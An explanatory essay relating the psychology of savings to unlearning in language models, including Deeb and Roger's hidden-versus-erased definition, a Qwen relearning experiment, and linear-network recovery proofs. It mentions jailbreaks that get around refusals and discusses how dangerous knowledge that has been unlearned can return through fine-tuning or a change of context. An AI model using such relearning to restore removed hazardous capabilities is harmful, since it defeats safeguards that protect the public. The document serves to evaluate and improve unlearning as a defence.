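# What classic savings research predicts about unlearning in large language models

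## Savings, and what unlearning is meant to do

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained AI model without training it again from scratch. Savings, a much older idea from the psychology of memory, is the reduction in effort needed to relearn something compared with learning it the first time. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns to predict the next word from a large body of text. If engineers alter it until it stops answering questions about a subject, the knowledge may be gone, or it may still be in the model where ordinary questions do not reach it. Psychologists faced the same uncertainty about people who could no longer recall what they had once learned, and found that relearning could reveal memories that direct questions missed.

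### Measuring a memory by relearning it

The method comes from the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885). His difficulty was that nobody can observe an idea that no longer comes to mind, still less say how much of it is left. So he measured work instead. With himself as the only subject, he learned series of nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without a mistake, left them alone for anything from 20 minutes to 31 days, and then learned them again to the same standard. If traces of the first learning remained, the second should take less time. The measure is a simple ratio:

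savings = (first learning effort − relearning effort) / first learning effort

Effort can be measured in time, repetitions or, for a computer model, training steps. Murre and Chessa (2023) explain the savings scale in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*. A score of 0 means relearning took as long as the first learning, 0.5 means it took half as long, and 1 means the learner had forgotten nothing. The score is negative if relearning took longer than the first learning.

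In one test, Ebbinghaus took 1,227 seconds to learn eight series of 13 syllables and 823 seconds to relearn them a day later. Each figure includes about 85 seconds of reciting, which he did not count as learning. Without the reciting, the first learning took 1,142 seconds and the relearning took 738, so he saved 404 seconds, or about 35% of the original learning time.

Ebbinghaus's average savings were 58.2% after about 20 minutes, 33.7% after one day, 27.8% after two days and 21.1% after 31 days. By then the loss was so slow that he expected the effect to disappear completely only after an indefinitely long time. He tested only himself, but *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) found a similar curve in a 22-year-old who spent 70 hours learning and relearning Dutch nonsense syllables.

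What does a score of 35% mean, beyond "some"? Murre and Chessa worked this out. Suppose that the strength of a memory grows at a steady rate *v* during study, so that a first learning time *L* builds a strength of *vL*, just enough to recite the list. After a delay, a fraction *f* of that strength survives. Relearning for a time *R* has to make up the rest:

*vL* = *f* × *vL* + *vR*

Dividing by *v* and rearranging gives (*L* − *R*) / *L* = *f*. The left side is savings, so savings equals the fraction of the memory that survived, regardless of the memory's original strength. The proof assumes that learning proceeds at a steady rate. Ebbinghaus's data fit that assumption closely, but neural networks seldom do. Savings of 20% in a network would therefore be a sign that some knowledge remained, but would not prove that a fifth of it did.

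### What recall and recognition miss

Savings appears to detect memories that even an easier test, such as choosing the right answer from a list, would miss. In 1978 the psychologist Thomas Nelson reported savings for pairs of numbers and nouns that people could neither recall nor recognise. People learned the pairs and came back later for a test. Nelson then had them relearn some of the pairs they had failed, along with new pairs made by shuffling the numbers and nouns of the other failed pairs. The old and new pairs used equally familiar material and differed only in whether the person had once learned the link.

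Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, suspected that Nelson's design had favoured savings because it used recall both to teach the pairs and to measure relearning. They reversed the bias by training 35 students through recognition, and tested them two to four weeks later. They focused on pairs that a student could no longer recall or recognise. After one further look, students recalled 38.3% of the old pairs and 25.3% of reshuffled pairs, which they had never learned. The 13-point gap is the evidence that some memory survived, because students could learn about a quarter of the pairs from that one look alone.

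It is less clear what had survived. It may have been a weak trace that a second look pushes over a threshold. Groninger and Groninger also suggest that the second look restores a lost route to the answer. A student who first linked 49 with "money" through the gold rush of 1849 might not think of the gold rush when shown 49 alone, but might well think of it again when shown both.

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) had already named this distinction in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. They read lists of words to 929 high-school students, introducing each word or group of words by its category ("weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon"). Half the students could see the category names when they wrote down the words they remembered, and half could not. All the students had learned under the same conditions, so any difference had to arise during recall. For a list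 of 48 words from 48 categories, the names raised recall by 19.8 words, or 126%. Guessing does not explain the gains, since lucky guesses would have accounted for less than a tenth of even the smallest reliable one.

Tulving and Pearlstone called a memory available if it is still in storage and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. They concluded that nobody can infer what is available from what is accessible. They left open the possibility that some of the words people failed to recall were no longer in storage.

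### The same measure in a neural network

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. Because everything the network learns is stored in the same weights, new learning can damage old learning. This problem, called catastrophic interference, looked like a serious flaw in the late 1980s because training a small network on a second set of sums erased most of what it had learned from the first.

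Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, tested whether a network that seemed to forget old sums after learning new ones had really lost them. French and Chater (2002), in *Using Noise to Compute Error Surfaces in Connectionist Networks*, credit them with the first use of Ebbinghaus's measure on a neural network, with effort counted in epochs, or complete passes through the training material. Hetherington and Seidenberg trained their network on 16 additions involving the number 1, and then on 16 involving the number 2. Five epochs into the second set, it got only 2.8 of the original 16 right on average. After 40 epochs, they brought back the 1s, mixed with additions involving 3, which the network had not been trained on. If the network had completely lost the 1s, it should learn both at the same rate.

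After three epochs, the share of correct answers on the 1s had risen from 12.5% to 86.3%, but over the first five epochs the network did about as well on the 3s. It did better on the 1s only over a longer period, making significantly fewer errors on them across the first 25 epochs. Hetherington and Seidenberg then trained the network from the start on both sets together and found no significant difference between them, which rules out the explanation that the 1s were easier. The savings were therefore real, but much smaller than the speed of the recovery alone would have suggested.

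### What unlearning changes

A modern language model is a neural network with billions of weights. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on a much smaller set of examples. It can take minutes or hours, while pretraining takes months.

A language model can contain knowledge that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Developers usually train models to refuse requests for it, but users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusal. Removing the dangerous text and repeating the pretraining would be a cleaner remedy, but *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that the size of the training data makes this impractical. Unlearning is meant to achieve a similar result with a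 short intervention on the finished model.

Such an intervention needs two collections of text, a forget set that the model should lose and a retain set that it should keep. The retain set matters because anyone can make a model forget a subject by ruining the whole model. Three methods recur in the research.

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. Normal training shifts the weights so that the training text becomes more probable, and gradient ascent shifts them so that the forget set becomes less probable. Engineers usually combine it with normal training on the retain set. They then minimise

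−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and α sets how much the retain set counts.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also lowers the probability of the forget set. Its updates shrink once that probability has fallen well below its level in the original model, so NPO is less likely than plain gradient ascent to ruin the model's other abilities.

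Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) alters a model's representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode an input. It disrupts these patterns in some layers when the input concerns the forget set, and is designed to preserve them for other inputs.

Gradient ascent and NPO have objectives based on how likely the model is to produce certain text, while RMU's objective is based on the model's internal activations as it processes text. None of these objectives directly measures what information remains in the weights, so a method can fully meet its objective without removing the knowledge.

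### Hidden and erased knowledge

Telling the two outcomes apart requires a definition of removal that does not refer to the model's answers, and Deeb and Roger supply one. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the right answer, or in 1949. They compare our world with an imagined one in which the organisation was founded in 1949 and the training text reflects that. Engineers in each world train a model and apply the same unlearning method to it. If the method has removed the information, the two sets of weights should not differ in any predictable way. They may still differ because training involves randomness, but nobody who received one of the models could use it to work out which world it came from.

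In mathematical form, let *Y* be the answer to the question, θ the weights after the original training, and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if and only if

*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0

Here *I* stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. When it is zero, the weights carry no information about the answer. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Knowing roughly what the World Health Organization is is enough to rule out a founding date a million years ago, so an unlearning method has not failed if the model can still do that. But general knowledge does not help in choosing between 1948 and 1949.

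Knowledge that meets this standard is erased, meaning that no method can infer it from the weights. Knowledge is hidden if it no longer appears in the model's answers but is still in the weights. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, hidden knowledge is available but not accessible, and erased knowledge is neither available nor accessible.

A model that declines to answer or gives wrong answers has not met this strict standard. Suppose engineers train the model to reply "1949" because the truth is 1948. In the imagined second world, the same procedure would make it reply "1948". Anyone who knows the procedure can work out the truth from the false answer, so the model still contains the information.

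Checking the definition directly would require training many models in many imaginary worlds. In practice, researchers attack the unlearned model and see whether the answers come back. If an attack recovers facts that the attacker could not have known or guessed, the facts were hidden. Recovering nothing is less informative, because the facts may have been erased or the attack may have been too weak.

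### Three predictions

Savings researchers and their successors have described forgetting as hiding knowledge more than erasing it. If unlearning in language models works the same way, three things should happen.

1. A model that has unlearned some facts will relearn them with less effort than a model that never saw them would need to learn them.
2. When the model relearns part of the forget set, held-out facts, which are facts from the forget set that the retraining leaves out, will come back as well.
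3. Unlearned answers will return when the context differs from the one in which the unlearning took place.

Fast relearning is Ebbinghaus's effect. Later work on neural networks predicts the recovery of held-out facts, because a network stores everything in the same weights, so a change that repairs one memory may repair others. The return in a new context, called renewal, comes from research on animal conditioning. A rat that has learned to fear a tone will gradually stop reacting if the tone sounds many times without harm, but it may freeze again when it hears the tone in a different cage.

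Some of these predictions are easier to test than others. If a fact returns because the context has changed, it must have been in the weights all along, since the model was never taught it again. The same is true of a fact that was held out of retraining, as long as the facts used in retraining give no clue to it. Deeb and Roger designed their experiment around that condition. Fast relearning is harder to interpret because retraining gives the model the same answers that the test is checking for.

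Calculating savings also requires knowing how much effort the original learning took. Ebbinghaus could time his first learning of a list, but there is no such record for a fact that a language model learned from sentences scattered through its pretraining data. The usual substitute is the learning effort of a never-trained baseline, a model as similar as possible that was not trained on the forget set. Suppose an unlearned model recovers its facts after 50 steps of fine-tuning. If the baseline needs 500 steps to learn them, savings are 90%. If it also needs 50, savings are zero, and the quick recovery shows only that these facts are easy to learn. Deeb and Roger's main objection to relearning time as a test of unlearning is that, without a reliable baseline, a count of steps cannot show whether the information was hidden or removed.

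Even with a good baseline, savings can overstate or understate what a model has kept. A model that has lost a fact may still relearn it quickly because it already knows the names and the style of question. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) therefore compares learned facts with controls in which the model saw the same names and answers but never the link between them. Methods that deliberately make a model slower or harder to fine-tune can instead push measured savings to zero or below, even if every fact remains in the weights.

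## A forgotten fact is relearned faster: a savings experiment in Qwen

To test the first prediction, fast relearning, Zhou taught a model made-up facts, let it forget them during later training, and measured how quickly it relearned them. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba with about 1.5 billion weights.

### One fact, three histories

Each fact links an invented name to one of eight possible answers. For example, the element of Myrorak is zoridium. Zhou discarded about one candidate fact in eight because the model already ranked the chosen answer first, which left 576 facts across six types of question. Zhou used 384 of them to tune the procedure and kept the other 192 for the final test, so that the tuning could not bias the result.

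Zhou gave every fact three different histories, each in a different copy of the model, to distinguish memory of the fact from familiarity with its name, answer and wording.

| History | First type of statement | Second type of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha | Dalooq's element is zoridium |
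| Wrong answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

The control history leaves out only the link between the name and the answer. In the wrong-answer history, the model practises the question about Myrorak's element but learns to get it wrong. Every fact went through every history, so differences in difficulty between facts do not bias the comparison. Zhou also stopped teaching all the copies in a group at the same point, once each had learned its own material to at least 90% accuracy. Otherwise, a difference in relearning might only have reflected how well each copy had learned its material.

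All the copies then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, which included none of the old ones. Zhou saved the models at intervals and started a separate relearning run from the saved weights for each fact and each history. In each run, the model trained on two new sentences stating the fact. Zhou checked its answers after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 updates (single adjustments of the weights), using test questions worded differently from the training sentences.

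### The size of the advantage

Zhou's main measure starts from *p*, the right answer's share of the probability that the model gives to the eight possible answers. It converts *p* into log-odds:

*L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The unit is the nat, which takes its name from the natural logarithm. A value of 0 means that the right answer is as likely as the other seven together, and blind guessing among eight answers gives −1.95. Each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The gain is the rise in *L* since the start of relearning, and

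savings = (gain for learned facts) − (gain for control facts)

averaged over the 192 facts and over the tests at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. Since the gain counts only the rise, a learned fact that starts ahead of its control gets no credit for the head start itself.

After 100 steps of the stream, roughly where forgetting was deepest, savings were 0.177 nats. That raises the odds of the right answer by about 19%, for example from a probability of 50% to 54%. Zhou ran the experiment with three seeds, which fix the random choices in training. The savings were 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162 nats, and the 95% confidence interval was above zero each time. The learned facts' lead over the control facts peaked after about two updates and had almost vanished by 16.

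This measure gives odd results when the model has forgotten little. At the start of the stream, savings were −4.89 nats, because a model that still retains a fact has little left to gain. The same model would score near 1 on Ebbinghaus's ratio. Between steps 50 and 250, where the measure is usable, savings stayed between about 0.18 and 0.21 nats while the models' answers got worse and then better again. How much a model seemed to have forgotten was therefore a poor predictor of how fast it would relearn.

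Zhou also converted the advantage into updates. A separate set of 192 facts that the model had never seen took a median of 3.7 to 4.0 updates to reach a probability of 90%. Learned facts reached it about 0.69 of an update sooner than control facts, a saving of about 18% of the updates needed to teach a fact from scratch. This result is rougher than the 0.177 nats because the figure for first learning comes from different facts, and because Zhou tested at two and four updates but not in between, so the 0.69 depends on interpolation. For one of the three seeds, the interval for the percentage saved ran from −2.6% to 44.4%.

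Having learned a wrong answer brought no advantage: savings for those facts averaged −0.002 nats relative to the controls, compared with 0.170 for correctly learned facts in the same runs. If practice at answering the question were enough to speed up relearning, the wrong-answer facts should have benefited. But "zoridium" also had to replace "queltrium", which could have cancelled a real benefit from practice. These facts needed about 5% more updates than the controls. Zhou therefore reports no evidence of a practice effect but does not claim that there is none.

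### How much the model had really forgotten

Nelson and the Groningen researchers looked for savings in items that people could neither recall nor recognise. The facts in Zhou's experiment were not forgotten that completely. After 100 steps, and before any relearning, the learned facts were still 0.38 to 0.43 nats ahead of the controls, a gap more than twice as large as the savings. The right answer had about one and a half times the odds it had in the control history. The experiment therefore shows that a model relearns partly forgotten facts faster, but it doesn't show this for facts that no longer affect the model's answers.

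A head start might also speed up learning by itself. Zhou checked this by estimating the savings for learned and control facts that started at the same level. One version of the estimate gave 0.22 to 0.26 nats, more than the unadjusted figure, so the head start does not seem to explain the result. Such estimates are weaker when few facts start at the same level, because they then rely on extrapolation.

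Zhou tried to force deeper forgetting by overwriting the facts with wrong answers at a higher learning rate. This cut the gap between learned and control facts to about 0.09 nats, but it also badly damaged the model. By the end, the model predicted the new material about as poorly as if it were choosing at random among 1,900 options for each token. The two sets of facts looked alike because the model could no longer answer anything, so Zhou left the attempt out.

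Results from the stream were better evidence that the facts were still there. The gap between learned and control facts was smallest at around steps 75 to 125, then widened to between 1.1 and 1.5 nats by step 250, although the model had seen none of the old facts in the meantime. Both histories had gone through identical training, so this partial recovery could only have come from information already in the weights. Unlike fast relearning, it cannot come from the answers supplied during a test.

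Zhou originally planned to avoid the head start by measuring savings at a point where learned and control facts produced equivalent behaviour. The plan set limits on two quantities, the gap in log-odds and the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The limit on the distance was 0.03, but the distance stayed at about 0.042 or above in every version of the training that left the model working.

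At first Zhou took this for a training failure. Zhou then compared models that had the same history and differed only in their seed, and even these were always at least 0.040 apart on average. The limit was stricter than the ordinary variation between training runs, so two models with the same history would have failed the test. The planned test therefore could not have settled the question. The learned and control histories may still not be equivalent, since a difference only slightly larger than the seed variation can matter.

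The same mistake is easy to make in unlearning research, where researchers usually judge an unlearned model against a separately trained baseline. A difference between the two is hard to interpret until someone has measured how much two baselines differ from each other. The wording of the questions also needs to stay fixed. When Zhou asked a single model the same question in different wordings, the average distance was 0.191, almost five times the seed variation.

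The way the facts were lost also limits the result. Zhou's stream taught new facts and never targeted the old ones, whereas gradient ascent and NPO directly make the old answers less likely. Zhou cites earlier experiments in which deliberately unlearned models also recovered the material faster than a model that had never seen it could learn it. But the 18% figure comes from one small model, one training recipe and invented facts. Previous studies disagree about whether larger models forget more or less, so there is no obvious way to extrapolate the figure to them. What a model retains may also fade eventually. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules, but their internal representations of those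 rules deteriorated only after far longer fine-tuning.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (O'Neill, 2026) studies a case closer to complete forgetting and tests it without relearning. O'Neill taught a model one fact after another and tracked the log-probability it gave to a sentence stating each fact, on a scale where 0 is the value before the lesson and 1 the value straight after it. The model later failed every test question about some facts taught by repeated statements, mostly answering with the newest fact instead, yet the sentences stating those facts still scored about 0.69. Teaching with varied examples left only three facts in this condition, so the result depends on the teaching method. A sentence can also stay probable partly because its name and wording are familiar, a confusion that Zhou's control history was designed to remove.

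### A lost first language in speech models

Savings also appear when a network loses an entire language. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) used speech recognition models to simulate international adoptees, children who switch languages when a family abroad adopts them. They trained each model on a first language until it had basic competence, which took 8,400 updates in most experiments, and then switched it abruptly to a second. The languages were English, French and German.

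A model that switched from training on German to training on French lost its German quickly. Plantinga and colleagues connected the part of the model that processes sound to the part of a German model that produces text, then measured how accurately the combination predicted the next piece of each word. Accuracy dropped to 25.9% within 4,000 updates of the switch. A model that received scrambled input in place of the sound scored 25.4%, so by this test almost nothing of the German remained. The model's French ended up almost as accurate as that of a model trained on French alone, at 93.6% against 93.7%.

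Plantinga and colleagues then trained the models on German again and counted the steps to 70% accuracy. The "adoptees", which had started in German, needed 14.3% fewer steps than models that knew only French (95% interval 12.3% to 16.2%). Part of that advantage might have come from having learned any earlier language, especially one related to German. To control for this, much as Zhou's control facts did for familiar names, the researchers also compared the adoptees with models that had started in English before switching to French. The adoptees still needed 12.8% fewer steps.

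To find where the advantage lay, Plantinga and colleagues swapped layers between the adoptee models and the French-only ones. The first four of the 12 layers in the sound-processing part handle acoustic detail before the network sorts it into distinct speech sounds. Swapping those four reduced the adoptees' advantage more than swapping any later group did. They write in the abstract that the advantage disappeared, but in the main text they claim only that a significant fraction of it did. It is safer to conclude that the early layers carried much of the savings, but perhaps not all.

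The models therefore kept mostly a sensitivity to the acoustic patterns of German, and the savings are not evidence that they kept any German words. Similarly, a language model might relearn a dangerous subject quickly because it still handles scientific prose well. Showing whether any dangerous facts had survived would require a control such as Zhou's.

### What human adoptees retain

For a time, the evidence from people suggested that a first language could be lost completely. In *Brain imaging of language plasticity in adopted adults*, Pallier, Dehaene and colleagues (2003) studied adults born in Korea who had grown up in French families. The adoptees did no better on tests of Korean than French people who had never heard it, and brain scans taken while they listened to Korean showed no difference either. In *Dominant-language replacement*, Hyltenstam, Bylund and colleagues (2009) disputed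 that the loss was complete, pointing to remnants of Korean in adoptees in Sweden.

Relearning gave a clearer answer. For *Early phonology revealed by international adoptees' birth language retention*, Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2017) recruited 29 Dutch speakers born in Korea, with no conscious knowledge of Korean, and 29 matched Dutch controls. Korean has three consonants where Dutch has a single "t" sound, and the words for "daughter", "moon" and "mask" can differ only in that consonant. Both groups practised telling the three consonants apart over 10 to 12 days.

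| Correct answers on the trained consonants | Before training | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean adoptees | 38.5% | 50.6% | 53.4% |
| Dutch controls | 38.3% | 43.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing among three options would score 33.3%. Choi and colleagues report in their supporting data that native Koreans scored 96%, so the adoptees had not recovered their first language in any practical sense. Before training, the adoptees did no better than the controls, consistent with Pallier and colleagues' findings. By the midway test, the adoptees had gained about 12 points and the controls about 5. The adoptees also did better than the controls on related consonants that the training had left out. Those who joined their Dutch families at three to five months gained as much as those who came at 17 months or later.

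In *Phonetic learning is not enhanced by sequential exposure*, Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2018) trained the same people on a Japanese distinction between long and short sounds that neither group knew, and the adoptees had no advantage. This suggests that changing languages early in life had not made them better at learning unfamiliar sounds in general. The English-to-French models serve as the same kind of control for the speech networks.

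In both people and networks, the benefit shows up early in relearning. *Early development of abstract language knowledge* (Choi, Cutler and Broersma, 2017) notes that the adoptees' lead grew most between the first test and the midway one. It also cites a study in which adoptees who had been learning Korean for about two years heard Korean sounds no better than their classmates. In Qwen, the equivalent lead had almost disappeared after 16 updates. An experimenter who checks only the end of relearning could therefore miss real savings.

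Some traces are visible without any retraining. In *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language*, Pierce, Klein and colleagues (2014) scanned young people born in China who had heard only French since they were adopted, an average of 12.6 years earlier. When they listened to Chinese tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish one word from another, their brain activity matched that of people who spoke both languages. In *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, Norman, Bylund and Thierry (2022) studied people adopted from China to Sweden. More than 15 years after adoption, their brains responded more strongly to differences between Mandarin tones than between Swedish vowels, as the brains of native Chinese speakers did.

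In people, as in the speech models, the traces seem to lie mainly at the level of sound. Chang, Perrachione and Lim, in *Evidence for Preserved Phonetic Sensitivity to Lexical Tones in Chinese International Adoptees*, tested nine adults whom American families had adopted from China. At an early stage of hearing, the adoptees tracked the pitch of Mandarin syllables about as accurately as native speakers did. They did not differ from English speakers in how well they understood word meanings or picked out Chinese sentences from other languages. The group was very small, and six of the nine had since had some contact with Mandarin, usually at college, which may partly explain their sensitivity to pitch. Chang and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it, because the adoptees who knew more Mandarin were not reliably better at the low-level tests.

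## Relearning some items restores others: the proof for small linear networks

The experiments on Qwen and the speech models measured how fast a model relearned material when trained on it again. The second prediction is that relearning some forgotten material also restores other forgotten material that the model is not retrained on. This idea came from work on small neural networks in the 1980s, in which rehearsing a few old memories also restored unrelated ones.

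### Rehearsing a few old memories

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, wanted a network to recover old memories temporarily without losing newer ones. They gave every connection two weights that add together, a slow one for lasting knowledge and a fast one that shrinks by 1% after each update. During rehearsal, the fast weights could cancel out recent changes to the slow ones, and the newer knowledge would return once the fast weights had faded. Their analysis applies equally to a network with one ordinary weight per connection.

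Hinton and Plaut's network had 10 input units, 100 hidden units (units between the input and the output) and 10 output units. They trained it on 100 associations, each linking one random string of ten 0s and 1s to another. After 1,300 passes through the whole set, it had learned them perfectly. They then trained it for 400 passes on only five new random associations, which damaged the original 100. Finally, they retrained it on 50 of the original associations and tracked its errors on the other 50.

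In the first few passes, the held-out associations improved almost as much as the retrained ones. The same happened when Hinton and Plaut retrained the network on only ten associations and held out 90. The strings were random, so the network could not have derived the held-out answers from a rule. Hinton and Plaut attribute the recovery to the weights that the associations share. Learning the five new associations had shifted these weights, and retraining on some of the old ones pushed all the weights back towards their earlier values.

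They calculated the size of the effect for a simpler network with no hidden units, after random noise has disturbed its weights. If each input unit is on half the time, a very small amount of retraining on one association improves another by a quarter as much, on average, as retraining on that other association directly. When the network retrains on *k* associations, a held-out one receives *k* of these quarter shares. A retrained one receives a full share from its own practice and *k* − 1 quarter shares from the rest. The ratio of the two improvements is

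held-out / retrained = 0.25*k* / (1 + 0.25(*k* − 1))

For 50 retrained associations this comes to 0.94, which agreed well with Hinton and Plaut's simulations of such networks. For ten it comes to 0.77. Both figures describe only the very start of retraining. The benefit to held-out associations weakens as retraining continues, and the calculation does not show how much recovery remains once the network has finished relearning.

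### Drift and projection

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that some of the recovery lasts in linear networks. They named the effect free-lunch learning because the network recovers items it has not practised.

Stone and Jupp's network has *n* inputs, one weight for each input, and a single output equal to the weighted sum *w* · *x*, where *x* is the list of input values and *w* is the list of weights. Each item pairs an *x* with a target output *d*, and its error is the squared difference between the network's output and *d*. The network first learns *n*₁ + *n*₂ items. Stone and Jupp assume that *n*₁ + *n*₂ is at most *n*, so that some set of weights *w*₀ gets every item exactly right.

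Forgetting adds a random drift *v* to the weights, which become *w*₀ + *v*. The drift is equally likely to point in any direction, so it is unrelated to any particular item, and it makes the network's answers to all the items somewhat wrong. The network then relearns *n*₂ of the items and does not practice the other *n*₁.

Many sets of weights get the relearned items right. In a network with two weights and one relearned item, these solutions form a straight line on a graph of one weight against the other. In a larger network, they form a flat space with *n* − *n*₂ dimensions. Each training update can only add multiples of the relearned inputs to the weights, and these inputs are at right angles to the space of solutions. Training therefore moves the weights to the nearest solution, which is called a projection in geometry.

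The drift has two perpendicular parts, one in the directions of the relearned inputs and the other in all the remaining directions. Only the first part made the relearned items wrong, so relearning cancels it completely and leaves the second unchanged. This helps the held-out items because both parts had contributed to their error, and now only the second does.

The size of the recovery follows from the same split. The expected error on a held-out item is proportional to the squared length of its input before relearning, and to the squared length of only the part at right angles to the relearned inputs afterwards. Relearning therefore removes a fraction of the expected error equal to the share of the input's squared length that lies in the relearned directions. If the inputs are random, the relearned ones cover *n*₂ of the *n* directions, so this share is *n*₂/*n* on average.

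Stone and Jupp's general formula is

expected recovery per held-out item = (*n*₂ / *n*²) × E[‖*x*‖²] × E[‖*v*‖²]

Recovery here means the fall in squared error, and the last two terms are the average squared lengths of an input and of the drift. The proof assumes that each input value has a variance of 1, so the average squared length of an input is *n*. It also sets the length of the drift to 1, whatever the size of the network, which reduces the formula to *n*₂/*n*. Under these assumptions, a held-out item has an average squared error of 1 before relearning, so *n*₂/*n* is also the fraction of the error that disappears.

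Suppose a network with 100 weights learns 100 items, forgets them through drift and relearns 90. The expected recovery on each of the other ten is 90/100, or 0.90. If the network has 1,000 weights and all else is the same, the expected recovery is 90/1,000, or 0.09.

Stone and Jupp checked the formula by simulating networks with 2 weights and with 100, relearning half the items each time. The average recovery was about 0.5 in both, as the formula predicts. Individual runs clustered closely around that average with 100 weights but varied much more with two. With two weights, relearning one item improves the other in about 68% of cases and makes it worse in nearly all the rest.

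### Why spare weights shrink the effect

In the example with 1,000 weights, the original 100 items constrain the network in only 100 directions. The other 900 aren't needed to get the answers right. Two random inputs in a space this large are almost at right angles, so very little of a held-out input lies in the directions that relearning corrects, and most of its error stays. Stone and Jupp point out that pruning, or removing unused connections, would strengthen the recovery. If the formula held for a language model with billions of weights and a few hundred forgotten facts, the expected recovery would be almost zero.

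Stone and Jupp worked out how often recovery happens, as well as its average amount. They first proved that relearning is always more likely to help the held-out items than to harm them. Every drifted set of weights where relearning would do harm has a mirror image on the other side of the space of solutions. Relearning takes both sets to the same point, and the mirror image gains at least as much as the original loses. Random drift is equally likely to produce either set, so help is at least as common as harm, and a further step shows that it is more common.

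They also proved that recovery becomes almost certain as the network grows, but only if the numbers of relearned and held-out items grow in proportion to the number of weights. For 100 weights and two sets of 50 items, their formula guarantees recovery in at least 90% of cases. With the same items and 1,000 weights, the guarantee falls to about 16%, which is weaker than what they had already proved, that recovery happens more than half the time. So the theorem gives no reason to expect near-certain recovery when a very large network forgets a small set of facts.

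The number of spare weights matters less if the inputs resemble one another. Stone and Jupp's inputs are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so they share no common direction. Hinton and Plaut's strings of 0s and 1s do share a direction, because none of their values are negative. Hinton and Plaut found that the benefit one held-out association gets from retraining another shrinks as the network grows if the input values average zero, but not if the values are 0 or 1.

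Applying Stone and Jupp's projection to inputs of 0s and 1s gives a rough estimate of how much relearning some items restores the others. About half of each input's squared length lies along a direction that all the inputs share, and relearning 50 items corrects nearly all the drift in that direction. This removes about half of the error on every other item, however many spare weights the network has. Recovery in a real network may therefore depend more on how much its items overlap than on how many weights it has.

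This mathematics is for linear networks, and Stone and Jupp accept that it may not carry over to some nonlinear ones. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) also treats learning each new task as a projection of the old weights onto the new task's solutions. But it notes that results of this kind can apply to deep networks in the "neural kernel" regime, where the weights move so little during training that the network behaves almost linearly.

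### Recovery and generalisation

If items follow a common rule, practising some of them teaches a network the rule, so it does better on the others even if it never learned them before. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, called this generalisation. They kept the word "recovery" for improvement that depends on the original learning, and argued that earlier explanations had not separated the two well enough.

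They found that networks with hidden units can show recovery without any generalisation. When they varied the conditions of learning, the amount of recovery changed along with how far the weights moved back towards the values they had after the original learning. This supports Hinton and Plaut's explanation in nonlinear networks.

According to Atkins and Murre, networks without hidden units do not show recovery on its own in this way, but Stone and Jupp's proof concerns recovery in such networks. The number of items may explain the difference. When the relearned set and the held-out set each contain at least as many items as there are weights, each set determines the weights completely. If the two sets require similar weights, learning either one will improve performance on the other, even in a network that had learned neither. Stone and Jupp exclude this case by assuming that the network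 has at least as many weights as items. Learning one set of random items then gives no particular reason to expect good performance on another. In their extreme example, a person stores French and unicycling in the same neurons and forgets both, and relearning to ride the unicycle could improve that person's French.

They also proved that learning new random items, instead of relearning forgotten ones, produces less recovery on average. Some recovery is still possible, and Harvey and Stone had reported a small, temporary one in 1996 after networks learned unrelated material. To show that relearning the old items in particular caused the recovery, an experimenter therefore needs a comparison in which the network practises new items. Ruling out generalisation also requires a never-trained baseline that practises the same items as the relearning network.

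### When weights decay, relearning does harm

The proof of recovery depends on random drift. In a later paper, Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, changed only the way the network forgets, and the result reversed. This time, forgetting multiplies every weight by the same factor *r*, for example 0.5, so that the weights shrink towards zero:

*w*₁ = *r* × *w*₀

The network's output on every item shrinks by the same factor. If the target is *d*, the output is now *rd*, which is (1 − *r*)*d* away from the target. Relearning some of the items restores part of the weights to their former size. This shifts the output on a held-out item by some amount (1 − *r*)*e*, where *e* depends on how the held-out input overlaps with the relearned ones. The remaining gap is

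(1 − *r*)(*d* − *e*)

This is an improvement only if *e* has the same sign as *d* and is not too large. Because the targets are random, *d* is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the value of *e*. Averaging the squares of *d* − *e* and *d* + *e* gives *d*² + *e*², which is larger than the original *d*² unless *e* is zero. On average, then, relearning makes the held-out items worse, by (1 − *r*)²*e*².

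With drift, the two parts of the error are unrelated, so removing one reduces the total error on average. With decay, the two parts must add up to exactly (1 − *r*)*d*. They often partly cancel, so removing one leaves the other at its full size.

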